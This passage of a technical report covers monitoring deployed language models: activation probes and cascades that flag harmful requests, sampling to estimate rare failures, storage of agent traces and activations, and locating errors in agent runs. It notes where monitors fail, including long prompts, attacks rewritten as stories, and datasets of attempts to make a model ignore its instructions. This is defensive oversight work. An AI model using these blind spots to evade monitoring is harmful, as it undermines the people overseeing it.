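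Poor predictions make the estimate less precise. Its variance is smallest when the probability of checking a record is proportional to the typical size of the model's error on that record. Nobody knows that size in advance, so Zrnic and Candès use the model's uncertainty instead. They also select some records uniformly at random, so that a record still has a reasonable chance of being checked when the model assigns high confidence to a wrong prediction.

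They tested the method on data whose true labels they already had, and measured how many fewer labels it needed for equally narrow intervals:

| What they estimated | Saving over random labels alone | Saving over random labels plus predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Joe Biden's messaging after the 2020 election | Over 85% | About 25% |
| Approval of Donald Trump's messaging | Over 70% | About 25% |
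| Relationship between age and income in California | About 80% | Over 60% |
| Link between two properties of proteins | Over 75% | 20% to 25% |

In three of the four cases, most of the saving came from using predictions, and choosing what to label added less.

The method depends on reliable uncertainty scores, but language models are often overconfident. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, used GPT-4o's stated confidence to choose which texts people should label for political bias, politeness and misinformation. The original method often gave wide confidence intervals because the model was confident about texts it had labelled wrongly. Those texts were unlikely to be selected for human labelling, so they received very large weights when they were. The revised method uses an initial set of labels to estimate how reliable the scores are, and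 moves towards uniform selection if they are poor. In these tests it was essentially never worse than uniform selection. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) develops a version that uses a fixed number of labels, whereas the original keeps to its labelling budget only on average.

None of the estimates by Zrnic, Candès and Li concerned an event as rare as one in 100,000, and their confidence intervals rely on approximations that need many informative labels. Suppose the million-run service uses a grader that marks 1% of the 995,000 baseline runs as suspicious and catches 90% of the failures among them. People check every marked run and a random 1% of the rest, about 19,800 runs. Of the 200 failures that the trigger missed, the grader would catch 180 if they entered the baseline sample, and each of these counts as 100 when found. The other 20 count as 10,000 each when found. People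 would find one of those 20 in only about one period in 500, and the estimate would then jump by 10,000. In the remaining periods, the estimate would leave them out.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports the same behaviour in experiments on code-writing models. When the sample covered few of the relevant kinds of failure, the weighted estimates were usually far too low, but they were far too high if the sample happened to include a single rare failure.

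An operator with access to the model can generate more runs instead of waiting for such failures. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) have a model write many answers and periodically shift computation to the unfinished ones that seem most likely to end in the failure, judging by the model's internal state. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than ordinary random sampling gives. Like the forecasts by Jones and colleagues, this method estimates the probability of a failure but does not record failures that users have already experienced.

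## Reading and keeping a language model's internal states, 2025 to 2026

A language model's answer and stated confidence often don't show that the answer is wrong. An operator who runs the model on its own machines can also examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and answer. Tesla's patent described a small classifier that used such numbers to find tunnel exits in camera images. In 2025 and 2026, researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested whether the same kind of classifier, called a probe, could detect dangerous requests to language models with little enough computation to check every request.

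### A score for every token

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model produces a list of numbers. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, and each list contains 8,192 numbers.

To train a probe, engineers collect texts and label each one, for example as harmful or harmless. They run the texts through the model and save the activations from one or more layers. The probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, as the classifiers in Tesla's cars do. This gives each token a score *z*, which the formula 1 / (1 + e^−*z*) turns into a probability. Training adjusts the probe's weights to bring the probabilities near 1 for harmful texts and near 0 for harmless ones. The language model doesn't change, but if its developer later retrains it, the probe needs retraining too.

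The probe needs little extra computation because the model already computes the activations to produce its answer. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, estimate that their best probe on Llama-3.3-70B needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate model with 8 billion parameters would need about 16 billion to read the same token, a million times as many. Normally only the firm that runs the model can use such a probe, because companies that use the model over the internet receive its text but not its activations.

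### From tokens to a whole text

The operator needs one decision per text, so the probe has to combine the scores of many tokens. The simplest way is to average them:

score = (*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₙ) / *n*

Averaging a probe's token scores works badly when a short harmful passage sits in a long text. Suppose harmful tokens score 6, harmless ones score −2, and the probe flags any text with an average above 0. A text with 50 harmful and 50 harmless tokens averages 2, so the probe flags it. If the same 50 harmful tokens appear in a text of 10,000 tokens, the average is −1.96, almost the same as for a harmless text, and the probe doesn't flag it.

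Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 study from Anthropic, addressed this with an exponential moving average. They first turn each token's score into a probability *s*. The running value *E* then moves halfway towards each new probability:

*E*ₜ = 0.5*s*ₜ + 0.5*E*ₜ₋₁

The score for the whole text is the highest value that *E* reaches. If *E* is 0.1 and the next token gets a probability of 0.9, *E* rises to 0.5. Three such tokens in a row raise it from 0.1 to 0.8. A single odd token therefore has less effect than a run of them, and long surrounding text no longer lowers the score.

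Other probes also use a maximum. One kind averages the scores within a short sliding window and takes the highest average. Another, called MultiMax, scores the tokens with several sets of weights and adds up the highest score from each set. An attention probe instead takes a weighted average of all the tokens and learns during training which tokens to weight more heavily.

A maximum has the opposite weakness to an average, because every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold and tokens are independent, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for a text of 1,000 tokens and 59% for a text of 900,000.

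### Asking a larger model about uncertain cases

A probe can also pass difficult cases to a slower and more accurate classifier, an arrangement called a cascade. A common version has two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

| Probe's score | What happens |
|---|---|
| τ₁ or lower | The system dismisses the text as harmless |
| Between τ₁ and τ₂ | A larger language model decides |
| τ₂ or higher | The system flags the text |

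The average cost per text is

cost = cost of the probe + *f* × cost of the larger model

where *f* is the share of texts that fall between the thresholds. Since the probe costs almost nothing, sending 2% of texts to the larger model reduces the cost to about a fiftieth of what it would take to check every text that way.

The lower threshold also limits recall. Suppose that of 100 harmful texts, 10 score below τ₁, 60 fall between the thresholds and 30 score above τ₂. If the larger model recognises 90% of the 60 it receives, the cascade catches 54 + 30 = 84. A perfect larger model would raise this only to 90, because the 10 texts that score below τ₁ never reach it.

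A cascade can still be more accurate than the larger model alone. The probe and the larger model make partly different mistakes, so the probe may dismiss some harmless texts that the larger model would have flagged. This works only if τ₁ is low enough that the probe dismisses few harmful texts.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) gives a method for choosing the two thresholds. The method starts by sending every labelled example to the larger model. It then returns examples to the probe from the two ends of the probe's ranking, where the probe is most certain, each time choosing those that add the least error per call saved. This produces a curve of the lowest error the method can reach for each number of calls to the larger model.

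### Conversations in which a mistake would be costly

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognise high-stakes conversations, in which a model's answer could lead to serious harm. A request for medical advice is usually high-stakes.

The probes take their input from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-4o wrote their training examples in various styles and languages. The researchers removed examples that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous, and those in which words such as "trivial" revealed the answer. They then tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical notes, conversations with chatbots, and dialogues in which a model used tools. GPT-4o labelled these too, and people checked some of its labels.

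For comparison, they gave the same task to six language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They prompted all six to classify the conversations and also retrained some as classifiers. The best probes reached an average AUROC above 0.91. They did about as well as the models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, but worse than the largest prompted models.

The difference was clearer at low false positive rates. At 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, but in a service with one failure in 100,000 runs, a 1% false positive rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms for every real failure. McKenzie and colleagues also removed ambiguous conversations from the tests, so real traffic would probably be harder to classify.

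Probes that average over tokens or use attention work better here than maximum-based probes, because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation rather than one passage. The best way to combine tokens therefore depends on what the operator wants to find. Detecting several kinds of failure may require several probes, which is practical because each one takes little computation.

Some of the probe's errors resembled those of a keyword search. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the researchers removed the word "emergency". Harmless context could also lower the score of a harmful request.

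The probe clearly improved with as few as 32 added labelled examples from the kind of conversation it would have to judge. With more such examples, it outperformed the best prompted model. Recording could give an operator these examples, among other things.

McKenzie and colleagues also tested a cascade that sent the conversations closest to the probe's median score to a language model and averaged its score with the probe's. With one retrained 8-billion-parameter model, sending 40% of conversations worked as well as sending all of them. But half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the high-stakes and other conversations overlapped near the median. In ordinary traffic, nearly all conversations near the median would be harmless, and the operator would have to send conversations ranked much closer to the top instead.

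### Attacks in very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such requests are difficult to identify because a request to find a weakness in a program may come from an attacker or the program's owner. They trained the probes on 3,175 examples, none of them long. For the tests, they inserted harmful and harmless requests into large amounts of ordinary computer code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

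| Method | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe, moving average and maximum | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax probe with 20 sets of weights | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
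| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The results show both weaknesses described above. The average missed nearly every attack, while one maximum-based probe flagged four out of five harmless prompts. The ten-token window avoided both weaknesses without long training examples. Training on long prompts gave similar results but cost 22 times as much, because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory.

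On short prompts, the attention probe missed only 10% of attacks. An operator who tested it only on short prompts might have deployed it without discovering that it failed on long ones.

Kramár and colleagues compared the methods by combining each one's error rates into a single figure, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. This weighted error was 2.04% for Flash and 2.64% for the ten-token window probe, which cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. A cascade of the two had a lower error than Flash alone and cost about a fiftieth as much.

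That last result is less certain than it sounds, because the confidence intervals overlap widely and the researchers used the test results to choose the best point on the curve, which may make it look slightly better than it is. The paper also gives two figures for the share of prompts that its best cascade sends to Flash, 8% and about 3%. If those prompts are of average length, sending 8% would cost about a twelfth as much as checking every prompt with Flash, and sending 3% would cost about a thirty-third as much.

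The probe also remained weak against disguised requests, missing 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, while Flash missed 21%. Google has nevertheless put probes that detect cyberattacks into the Gemini service.

### A month of traffic to Claude

Anthropic first studied a similar question about biological weapons. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes on about 70,000 computer-generated prompts, half of them harmful, and tested the probes on new prompts. The harmful test prompts included about 2,500 that people wrote while trying to get past earlier safeguards.

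The baselines were separate classifiers trained from smaller models in the same family. The moving-average probe performed between a classifier 2% of the main model's size and one 9% of its size. The plain average did worse than the smallest classifier, at 0.6%. As the first stage of a cascade, the moving-average probe cut the cost by more than a factor of ten without a significant loss of accuracy. The costs are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential. Nobody had yet tried to defeat these probes directly, so the tests may overstate how well the probes would work against a determined attacker.

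In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) developed the method into a system for real traffic. Their probe reads the activations from all layers and updates its score while the model writes, so it can react before the answer is complete.

Training such a probe raises a problem with labels. People or software label a whole exchange as harmful, but its first half may be quite ordinary. If training demanded a high score for every token, the probe would learn to suspect ordinary openings. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 tokens and give each position *t* in the text a weight based on the averaged score *z̄*:

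weightₜ = e^*z̄*ₜ / (sum of e^*z̄* over all positions)

A position with an averaged score of 3 has about 148 times the weight of one with a score of −2. The probe therefore receives almost no penalty for giving a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful exchange, but a large one for giving a high score in a harmless exchange. This also helps with recording, because a reviewer can use the scores to find where in a long exchange the trouble began.

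The probe did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to get dangerous information. It did worse when it read fewer layers. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than combining two separate classifiers, because the probe's errors were less similar to the classifiers' errors. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions.

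In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. A weighted average of their scores then determines whether the system refuses. Anthropic ran this as a shadow deployment, scoring traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 without blocking any of it. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all exchanges.

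The system needed about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier classifier that read every exchange. Sending only 5.5% of traffic to the second stage would by itself cut the computation to about an eighteenth. Much of the remaining saving probably comes from the newer Haiku classifier, which needs about a third as much computation as the earlier one. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for its first generation of classifiers.

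These figures show how often the system raises an alarm in real use, but they don't show its recall. To measure recall, Anthropic would have to know how many harmful exchanges were in the other 99.95% of traffic. People it hired to attack the system found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. This is good evidence about deliberate attacks, but little evidence about the kinds of harmful exchanges that the attackers had no reason to try.

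### Datasets the probe has never seen

A trigger meant to find unknown failures has to work on examples that differ from its training data. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested this with 13 public datasets and three open models. They trained each probe on all but one of the datasets and tested it on the one left out. Nine of the datasets contained malicious prompts, such as attempts to make a model ignore its instructions.

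At a false positive rate of 1%, a simple probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an average recall of 31%, ranging from 4.9% to 77.7% depending on the dataset. On the dataset with the lowest recall, the probe would have missed 19 of every 20 attacks if used as a trigger, even though its AUROC, a measure of overall ranking, was a respectable 83%. An operator who deploys such a probe can't tell in advance where in this range its recall will fall for an unfamiliar kind of attack.

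David and Fomin then added a short instruction after the user's message that tells the model to classify the input as malicious or benign. The probe reads the activations at the end of this instruction, and the system removes the instruction before the model writes its answer, so the user sees no difference. Average recall rose from 31% to 51% on Llama and from 18% to 42% on Google's Gemma, but only from 30% to 35% on Alibaba's Qwen. On one dataset, recall on Qwen fell from 14.9% to 0.5%.

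The instruction is therefore worth trying, but an operator would have to test it on each model. David and Fomin work for Zenity, a company that sells security products for AI agents, but the paper also reports their less favourable results. They tested only single chat messages, not the long records of tool calls that agents produce.

### Using the score to decide what to record

All five papers use the score to decide whether to refuse a request or examine it more closely. None reports using it to decide which runs to record. Doing so would require few software changes, since the system already scores every run, but the papers' results don't carry over directly because recording has different drawbacks from refusing.

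A mistaken refusal affects a user immediately, whereas an unnecessary record takes up storage and may intrude on someone's privacy. An operator with permission to keep the data could therefore set a lower threshold for recording than for refusing. In a service like Anthropic's, the operator might record the 5.5% of exchanges that the probe flags. Those records would include any exchanges that the second stage cleared by mistake, which the operator would miss by recording only refusals.

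The probes also target misuse or high stakes, not mistakes by the model. None of the papers tested a probe for detecting when an agent books the wrong date. To train one, engineers would need a collection of wrong bookings, and the model's activations during those bookings would have to differ from its activations during correct ones. They may not differ if the agent has only misread the date.

McKenzie and colleagues' probe could still be useful for failures of this kind. It can flag conversations in which wrong medical advice would matter, though it can't detect whether the advice is wrong. An operator could then randomly keep 1% of ordinary runs and 20% of high-stakes ones. If the operator stores these sampling probabilities with the records, it can still estimate how often failures occur overall.

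### What the activations would take up

An operator who records a run also has to decide whether to keep the activations. For a model with 80 layers, 8,192 numbers per layer and two bytes per number, each token produces

80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes

or about 1.31 megabytes. A run of 10,000 tokens produces 13.1 gigabytes. The text itself takes far less space, because the operator can store each token as its number in the model's vocabulary. At four bytes each, 10,000 tokens take 40 kilobytes.

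The table compares the options for the earlier service with a million runs a day and a trigger that fires on about 5,000 of them, assuming that every run has 10,000 tokens:

| Record | One run | 5,000 flagged runs | All 1,000,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations from all 80 layers | 13.1 GB | 65.5 TB | 13.1 PB |
| Activations from one layer | 164 MB | 819 GB | 164 TB |
| One layer, averaged over the run | 16 kB | 82 MB | 16 GB |
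| One probe's score for each token | 40 kB | 200 MB | 40 GB |
| Token numbers | 40 kB | 200 MB | 40 GB |

Storing every layer for every run is impractical, but storing one layer for the flagged runs is not especially expensive. McKenzie and colleagues paid less than $10 a month to store 414 gigabytes of datasets and activations. At that price, storing thirty days of flagged runs would cost up to about $600 a month for one layer and $47,500 a month for all 80 layers.

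When a trigger fires late in a run, software has normally already reused the memory that held the activations of earlier tokens. To keep them, the operator would need a temporary buffer like the one in Hindsight. If a machine processes 1,000 tokens a second, the activations from all 80 layers take up 1.31 gigabytes a second, so a 100-gigabyte buffer can hold 76 seconds of them. If the operator saves only one layer, the buffer can hold about 1.7 hours.

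Storing only one layer's internal states means choosing the layer before anyone knows what the failure will look like. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 after comparing how well probes worked on each layer, while David and Fomin read layers about two-thirds of the way through their models. Anthropic's probe worked best when it used all the layers. A layer chosen for one kind of failure may be poor for detecting another kind later.

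For research, Kramár and colleagues recommend storing activations on disk so that engineers can try new probes quickly without rerunning the language model. Their probes read a single layer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, whose probe reads every layer, instead generate the activations afresh during training.

Storing only a probe's scores takes little space and shows when the scores rose, but they measure only what the probe was trained to detect. Scores for biological weapons would probably be useless to an operator who later discovers a problem with financial advice. Storing an average of one layer's activations lets the operator check for some other problems later, though averaging dilutes short signals, as it does in the averaging probe.

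It is also uncertain how much activations reveal beyond what is in the text. McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether some dangerous states can be detected only from a model's internals. Anthropic found that probes and text classifiers make different errors, which suggests that activations can be useful, but a careful reader of the text might have caught the cases the classifiers missed.

Deleting the text but keeping the activations would still leave a privacy problem, because activations are computed from the user's words and contain information about them. Probes depend on that information.

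### Recomputing the activations

An operator can avoid most of this storage by keeping the token IDs and a copy of the exact model. An engineer can later run the recorded tokens through the model again to produce the activations for any layer. The engineer can also append an instruction like David and Fomin's and see how a probe would have scored the run with it.

An engineer can recompute the internal states by feeding the model the original input and answer together, so the model doesn't have to repeat the random choices it made while writing. By the formula that McKenzie and colleagues use, reading 10,000 tokens with Llama-3.3-70B takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations. Two modern data-centre chips should do that in a few seconds. Saving the states instead means storing 13 gigabytes for months in case someone needs them.

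The weights must be the same as in the original run. A provider can update a model without changing its public name, so the operator has to record an identifier for the exact version and keep a copy of its weights after the service switches to another version. At two bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 gigabytes, about as much as the full activations of eleven runs, and one copy serves all the runs of that version. A customer who uses the model over the internet depends on the provider to keep that copy.

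Even with the same weights, the numbers may differ slightly. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. One common 16-bit format keeps eight significant binary digits, so 256 + 1 rounds to 256, and adding another 1 still gives 256. If the computer adds the two ones first, it gets 258.

A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its software may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. The activations from one user's run can therefore depend slightly on how many other people were using the service. An engineer who replays the run alone, or on another type of chip, may not get exactly the same values.

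Small numerical differences in a rerun usually do little harm if the engineer feeds in the recorded answer. A probe's score might change from 0.501 to 0.499, which matters only if the threshold is 0.5. The differences can matter more if the engineer has to generate the answer again, because when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. The operator should therefore store the model's output as well as its input.

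Some models send each token to only a few of their many internal parts, called experts. A small difference can also change which experts receive a token, and the activations may then differ considerably even when the text is the same.

Engineers can prevent batch size from affecting the results by using routines that always add numbers in the same order, though these are often slower. They can also check a replay by comparing its probe scores with the original ones, if the operator stored them. The stored scores take no more space than the tokens. Scores that match closely suggest that the replay used the right model and input. A large difference at one token shows where the runs began to diverge.

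A replay also needs everything the model read, including instructions the user never saw and any tool results. Suppose an agent reads a web page with flight prices, and the page changes an hour later. If the log contains only the page's address, the engineer can recompute the activations only up to the point where the agent opened the page, because later activations depend on the original text, which is gone.

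## Recording AI agents that fail without an error, 2024 to 2026

To replay an agent's run, an engineer needs everything the model read, including tool results. Many traces leave this text out, partly because the common conventions for recording agents exclude it by default.

### What an agent's trace contains

An agent works in a loop. The model reads the task and asks for a tool, software runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model reads the longer text and decides what to do next. Each turn adds spans to the trace. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* and *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* give these steps standard names, so that one tool can read traces from many kinds of agent:

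| Step | Name of the span | Fields it can normally hold | Fields the operator must switch on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting an agent | `invoke_agent` | Agent's name and version, conversation identifier | Instructions and messages |
| Model call | `chat` | Model requested, model that answered, token counts, reason it stopped | Instructions and messages |
| Tool call | `execute_tool` | Tool's name, type of error if the call failed | Arguments and result |
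| Document search | `retrieval` | Name of the data source | Query and documents found |

Honeycomb, a company that sells monitoring software, recommends that an agent handing work to another agent create the `invoke_agent` span. The second agent then records its own model and tool calls under its own name, so an engineer can see where responsibility passed between them.

The fields in the last column are off by default because they may be very large and may contain private data. OpenTelemetry suggests putting the text in the trace mainly for testing before release. For production services with heavy traffic or sensitive data, it recommends storing the text separately, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference to it in the trace.

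The code that uploads the text should run for every model call, even if the sampler drops the trace. This lets an operator keep all the text but only a sample of the traces. Dropping a trace also drops its reference to the text, so the operator needs another way to find the text, such as an index by conversation. OpenTelemetry has not yet documented a common way to record these references.

Some widely used products already export traces, logs or metrics. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows a trace from Copilot, a coding assistant, with one `invoke_agent` span above a series of model and tool calls. OpenAI's Codex exports log events and metrics. Anthropic's Claude Code exports both as well, and its support for traces is in beta.

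The conventions are unfinished, so field names can still change. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, where they still had "Development" status and no official release on 21 August. In one earlier version, the field for the model's provider changed from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name` (Greptime, 2026). A trigger that relies on the old name would stop firing after such an update, without any error. To prevent this, OpenTelemetry says existing instrumentation should keep the old names until the operator opts in to the new ones, but an operator with several services may then have both in use.

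### A wrong booking, step by step

Suppose a traveller in London writes to an agent on 24 September and asks for a flight to Lisbon on "5/11", meaning 5 November. The agent reads the date in the American order and books 11 May. Its trace might look like this:

| Span | What happened | Time | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| `chat` | The model reads the request and asks for a search | 2.1 s | None |
| `execute_tool` | The search tool returns flights for 11 May | 1.3 s | None |
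| `chat` | The model picks a flight | 2.4 s | None |
| `execute_tool` | The booking tool buys the ticket | 2.8 s | None |
| `chat` | The model tells the traveller that the flight is booked | 1.6 s | None |

The run takes 10.2 seconds, which is normal for this agent. An operator who reuses sampling rules from a web service might keep every trace with an error, the slowest 1%, and a random 1% of the rest. This run has no error and is not slow, so the sampler would have a 99% chance of deleting it.

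These rules worked for web services because failures usually came with an error code or a long delay. The tianpan.co blog post *The OpenTelemetry Tail Sampler That Dropped Exactly the LLM Spans* gives a similar example, in which a chatbot tells a customer to cancel a service to update an address. The answer arrives in 1.4 seconds in the correct format, and the trace expires an hour before the engineers look for it. The example seems to be an illustration, and the post gives no data on how often this happens.

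Even if the random sample included the wrong booking, the default fields would show only that the agent called a search tool and a booking tool and that both calls succeeded. The traveller's "5/11" is in the messages and the agent's "11 May" is in the tool's arguments, which are recorded only if the operator turns on recording for both.

### Triggers for agents

An operator can add triggers that use more of what happens during and after a run:

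| Trigger | Example | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool error | The payment tool returns an error | The agent reports a booking although the payment failed | A valid call with the wrong date |
| Repeated calls | The agent sends the same search three times | A loop without progress | A mistake made once, or a loop in which the agent rewords each search |
| Unusual cost | The run uses ten times the usual number of tokens for such a task | An agent that has lost track of its task | A cheap mistake |
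| User correction | The traveller cancels the ticket or writes "I said November" | Mistakes that users notice and act on | Mistakes that users notice too late or never |
| Failed later check | Software finds that the ticket's date differs from the request | Mistakes that someone has written a check for | Mistakes that the check shares with the agent |
| Baseline sample | The operator keeps a random 1% of runs | Common failures that no trigger describes | Nearly all rare failures |

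The first three are easy to add because software can compute them from the trace. However, an agent often recovers from a tool error by trying again, so many of the flagged runs will be harmless. The sampler may also check only the top span for errors, so Honeycomb advises passing a failed tool call's error status up to its parent. To detect repeated calls, software has to compare their arguments, which may be private. It could store only a hash of the arguments, a short code that is the same whenever the arguments are the same.

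A cost trigger needs a separate threshold for each kind of task. A long research task may normally use a hundred times as many tokens as a flight booking, so with a single threshold the trigger would fire on ordinary research and miss a booking agent stuck in a loop.

None of these three would fire on the wrong booking. A user correction would help only if the traveller read the confirmation carefully. If he cancels the ticket the same evening, the operator can still save the trace, but if he only notices the mistake at the airport on 5 November, the operator will need to have kept the trace for six weeks.

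A later check could catch the mistake at once. tianpan.co suggests having a small model grade each answer and write its score into the trace, so that the tail sampler can keep every trace with a low score. OpenTelemetry's conventions now include an event for such scores. But a grader that also reads "5/11" as 11 May will approve the booking. A simple rule might do better here, such as flagging any booking where the traveller wrote the date only in numbers and both numbers are 12 or less. An engineer would probably think of this rule only after seeing the failure once.

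Each new trigger also adds false alarms. If five triggers each fire independently on 0.5% of harmless runs, at least one will fire on about 2.5% of those runs (1 − 0.995⁵). In the service with a million runs a day, reviewers would have to read nearly 25,000 harmless traces daily, about five times as many as with one trigger. The operator should record which trigger fired, so that reviewers can start with the most precise triggers and engineers can remove those that find no failures.

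### Finding the step that went wrong

Once the operator has a trace of a failed run, someone has to find the mistake in it. A long run may have hundreds of steps, and the mistake may come long before its first visible effect. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues (a different group from the developers of Hindsight) tested whether language models could find the mistake. They collected 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents worked together.

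They first had to define the step to look for. Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽*ⁱ*,*ᵗ*⁾ be the run that results from correcting agent *i*'s action at step *t* and letting the rest follow properly. The action is a decisive error if

*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ⁽*ⁱ*,*ᵗ*⁾) = 0

If there are several such steps, the earliest counts. In the wrong booking, it is the model's request to search for 11 May, because the later steps would have led to the right ticket if the date had been right.

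Three experts read the logs and labelled the decisive error in each. They needed about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. At that speed, diagnosing the eight failures a day that the earlier trigger catches would take nearly four hours, after someone had picked them out of 5,008 flagged runs.

The best automated method for identifying the agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best for identifying the step was right in 14.2%. Identifying the agent is easier because one agent may take many of the steps.

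The logs in this test contained what the agents wrote but not everything they had read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that in at least 21% of these cases a developer couldn't reliably find the cause from such logs. They built a new test with 220 failed runs from three systems, recording the full input to every step, the tool logs and the agents' configuration. They then removed parts of the record to measure what each was worth:

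| What the model could use | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace, and the ability to rerun the system from a chosen step | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Trace without configuration and other metadata | 57% | 23% |
| Trace without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Trace without either | 54% | 17% |

Leaving out the inputs alone cut the share of correctly located steps by more than a third, and OpenTelemetry's default leaves out both inputs and outputs. The models in this table were given the correct answer to each task, which an operator usually doesn't have. Without it, the share of steps correctly located from the full trace fell from 30.3% to 26.1%.

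Newer methods do better, though not consistently. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 72.3% accuracy in identifying the agent responsible for a failure and 50.0% in identifying the step, using a method that first filters out irrelevant details. *ReCast* (2026) had three recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, judge one step at a time, and they found the right step in only 11% to 32% of cases. Judging steps one at a time may partly explain the low accuracy. In tests by Chen and colleagues, models located 16.7% of the decisive steps this way, compared with 28.1% when they received the whole trace at once.

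The percentages also depend on how researchers assign blame. Suppose a second agent was assigned to check the booking and approved it. Chen and colleagues would call the checker's step decisive, because the system could still have recovered until then. The decisive step would be the original search under the definition by Zhang, Yin and colleagues. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes labels for individual steps as costly and often ambiguous, and proposes a method that learns without them.

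All these tests use runs that the researchers already knew had failed. They measure how well a model can diagnose a failure, but an operator whose agent made a wrong booking that nothing flagged must first discover the failure.

### When the run outlasts the buffer

An agent may work for hours, and its user may not look at the result until the next day. Suppose 10,000 agents each write 2 megabytes of trace data an hour. Together they fill 20 gigabytes an hour, so a shared buffer of 100 gigabytes has an event horizon of

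100 GB / (10,000 × 2 MB per hour) = 5 hours

If an agent makes a mistake at 4 p.m. and its user discovers it at 9 the next morning, the system will already have overwritten the record, at about 9 p.m.

A tail sampler has a related problem because it decides whether to keep a trace after a fixed wait. OpenTelemetry's collector waits 30 seconds by default, so it would decide about a six-hour task almost at the beginning. Waiting six hours would mean holding up to 120 gigabytes in memory for these agents, and the collector would still decide before the user had seen the result.

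The simplest solution is a longer buffer on disk. Keeping everything for 24 hours takes 480 gigabytes. Keeping it for six weeks, long enough for the traveller to reach the airport, takes about 20 terabytes, which would cost less than $500 a month at the price McKenzie and colleagues paid to store their activations. This is possible because agents produce text slowly. The busy web server in the earlier example would have needed 58 terabytes per machine for the same period.

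tianpan.co proposes a version of this in which the operator holds each whole conversation for some days and deletes it only if no complaint arrives. The conversation, and not the single trace, then becomes the unit to keep, which matters when the cause of a bad answer lies several messages earlier.

An operator who can't keep everything for that long could save checkpoints, which are copies of an agent's state at certain moments. Each checkpoint holds the text the model is working from, the agent's files, and its place in the task. An engineer can restart the agent from a checkpoint to see whether it makes the same mistake, but the restarted agent may behave differently, and the steps between checkpoints are lost.

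The operator could also save part of a run early, before anyone knows how it will end. A weak sign of trouble, such as one failed tool call, wouldn't justify an alarm but could be enough to copy the last hour of the trace to permanent storage. For six weeks of data from the 10,000 agents, the options compare roughly as follows:

| Method | Assumption | Storage | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
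| Longer buffer | Everything stays on disk | 20 TB | Nothing within the six weeks |
| Checkpoints | 200 kB per agent every hour | 2 TB | The steps between checkpoints |
| Early partial saving | A weak sign saves 5% of all agent hours | 1 TB | Every hour without such a sign |

The assumptions are only illustrative, and early partial saving depends most on choosing a good sign to trigger it. A rule triggered by tool errors would not record the wrong booking. A rule that saves the preceding steps whenever an agent does something hard to reverse, such as making a payment or deleting a file, would record it, because nobody has to recognise the mistake first. That rule would also record every correct booking, so it suits agents that take such actions only occasionally.

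### Changing the rules from a server

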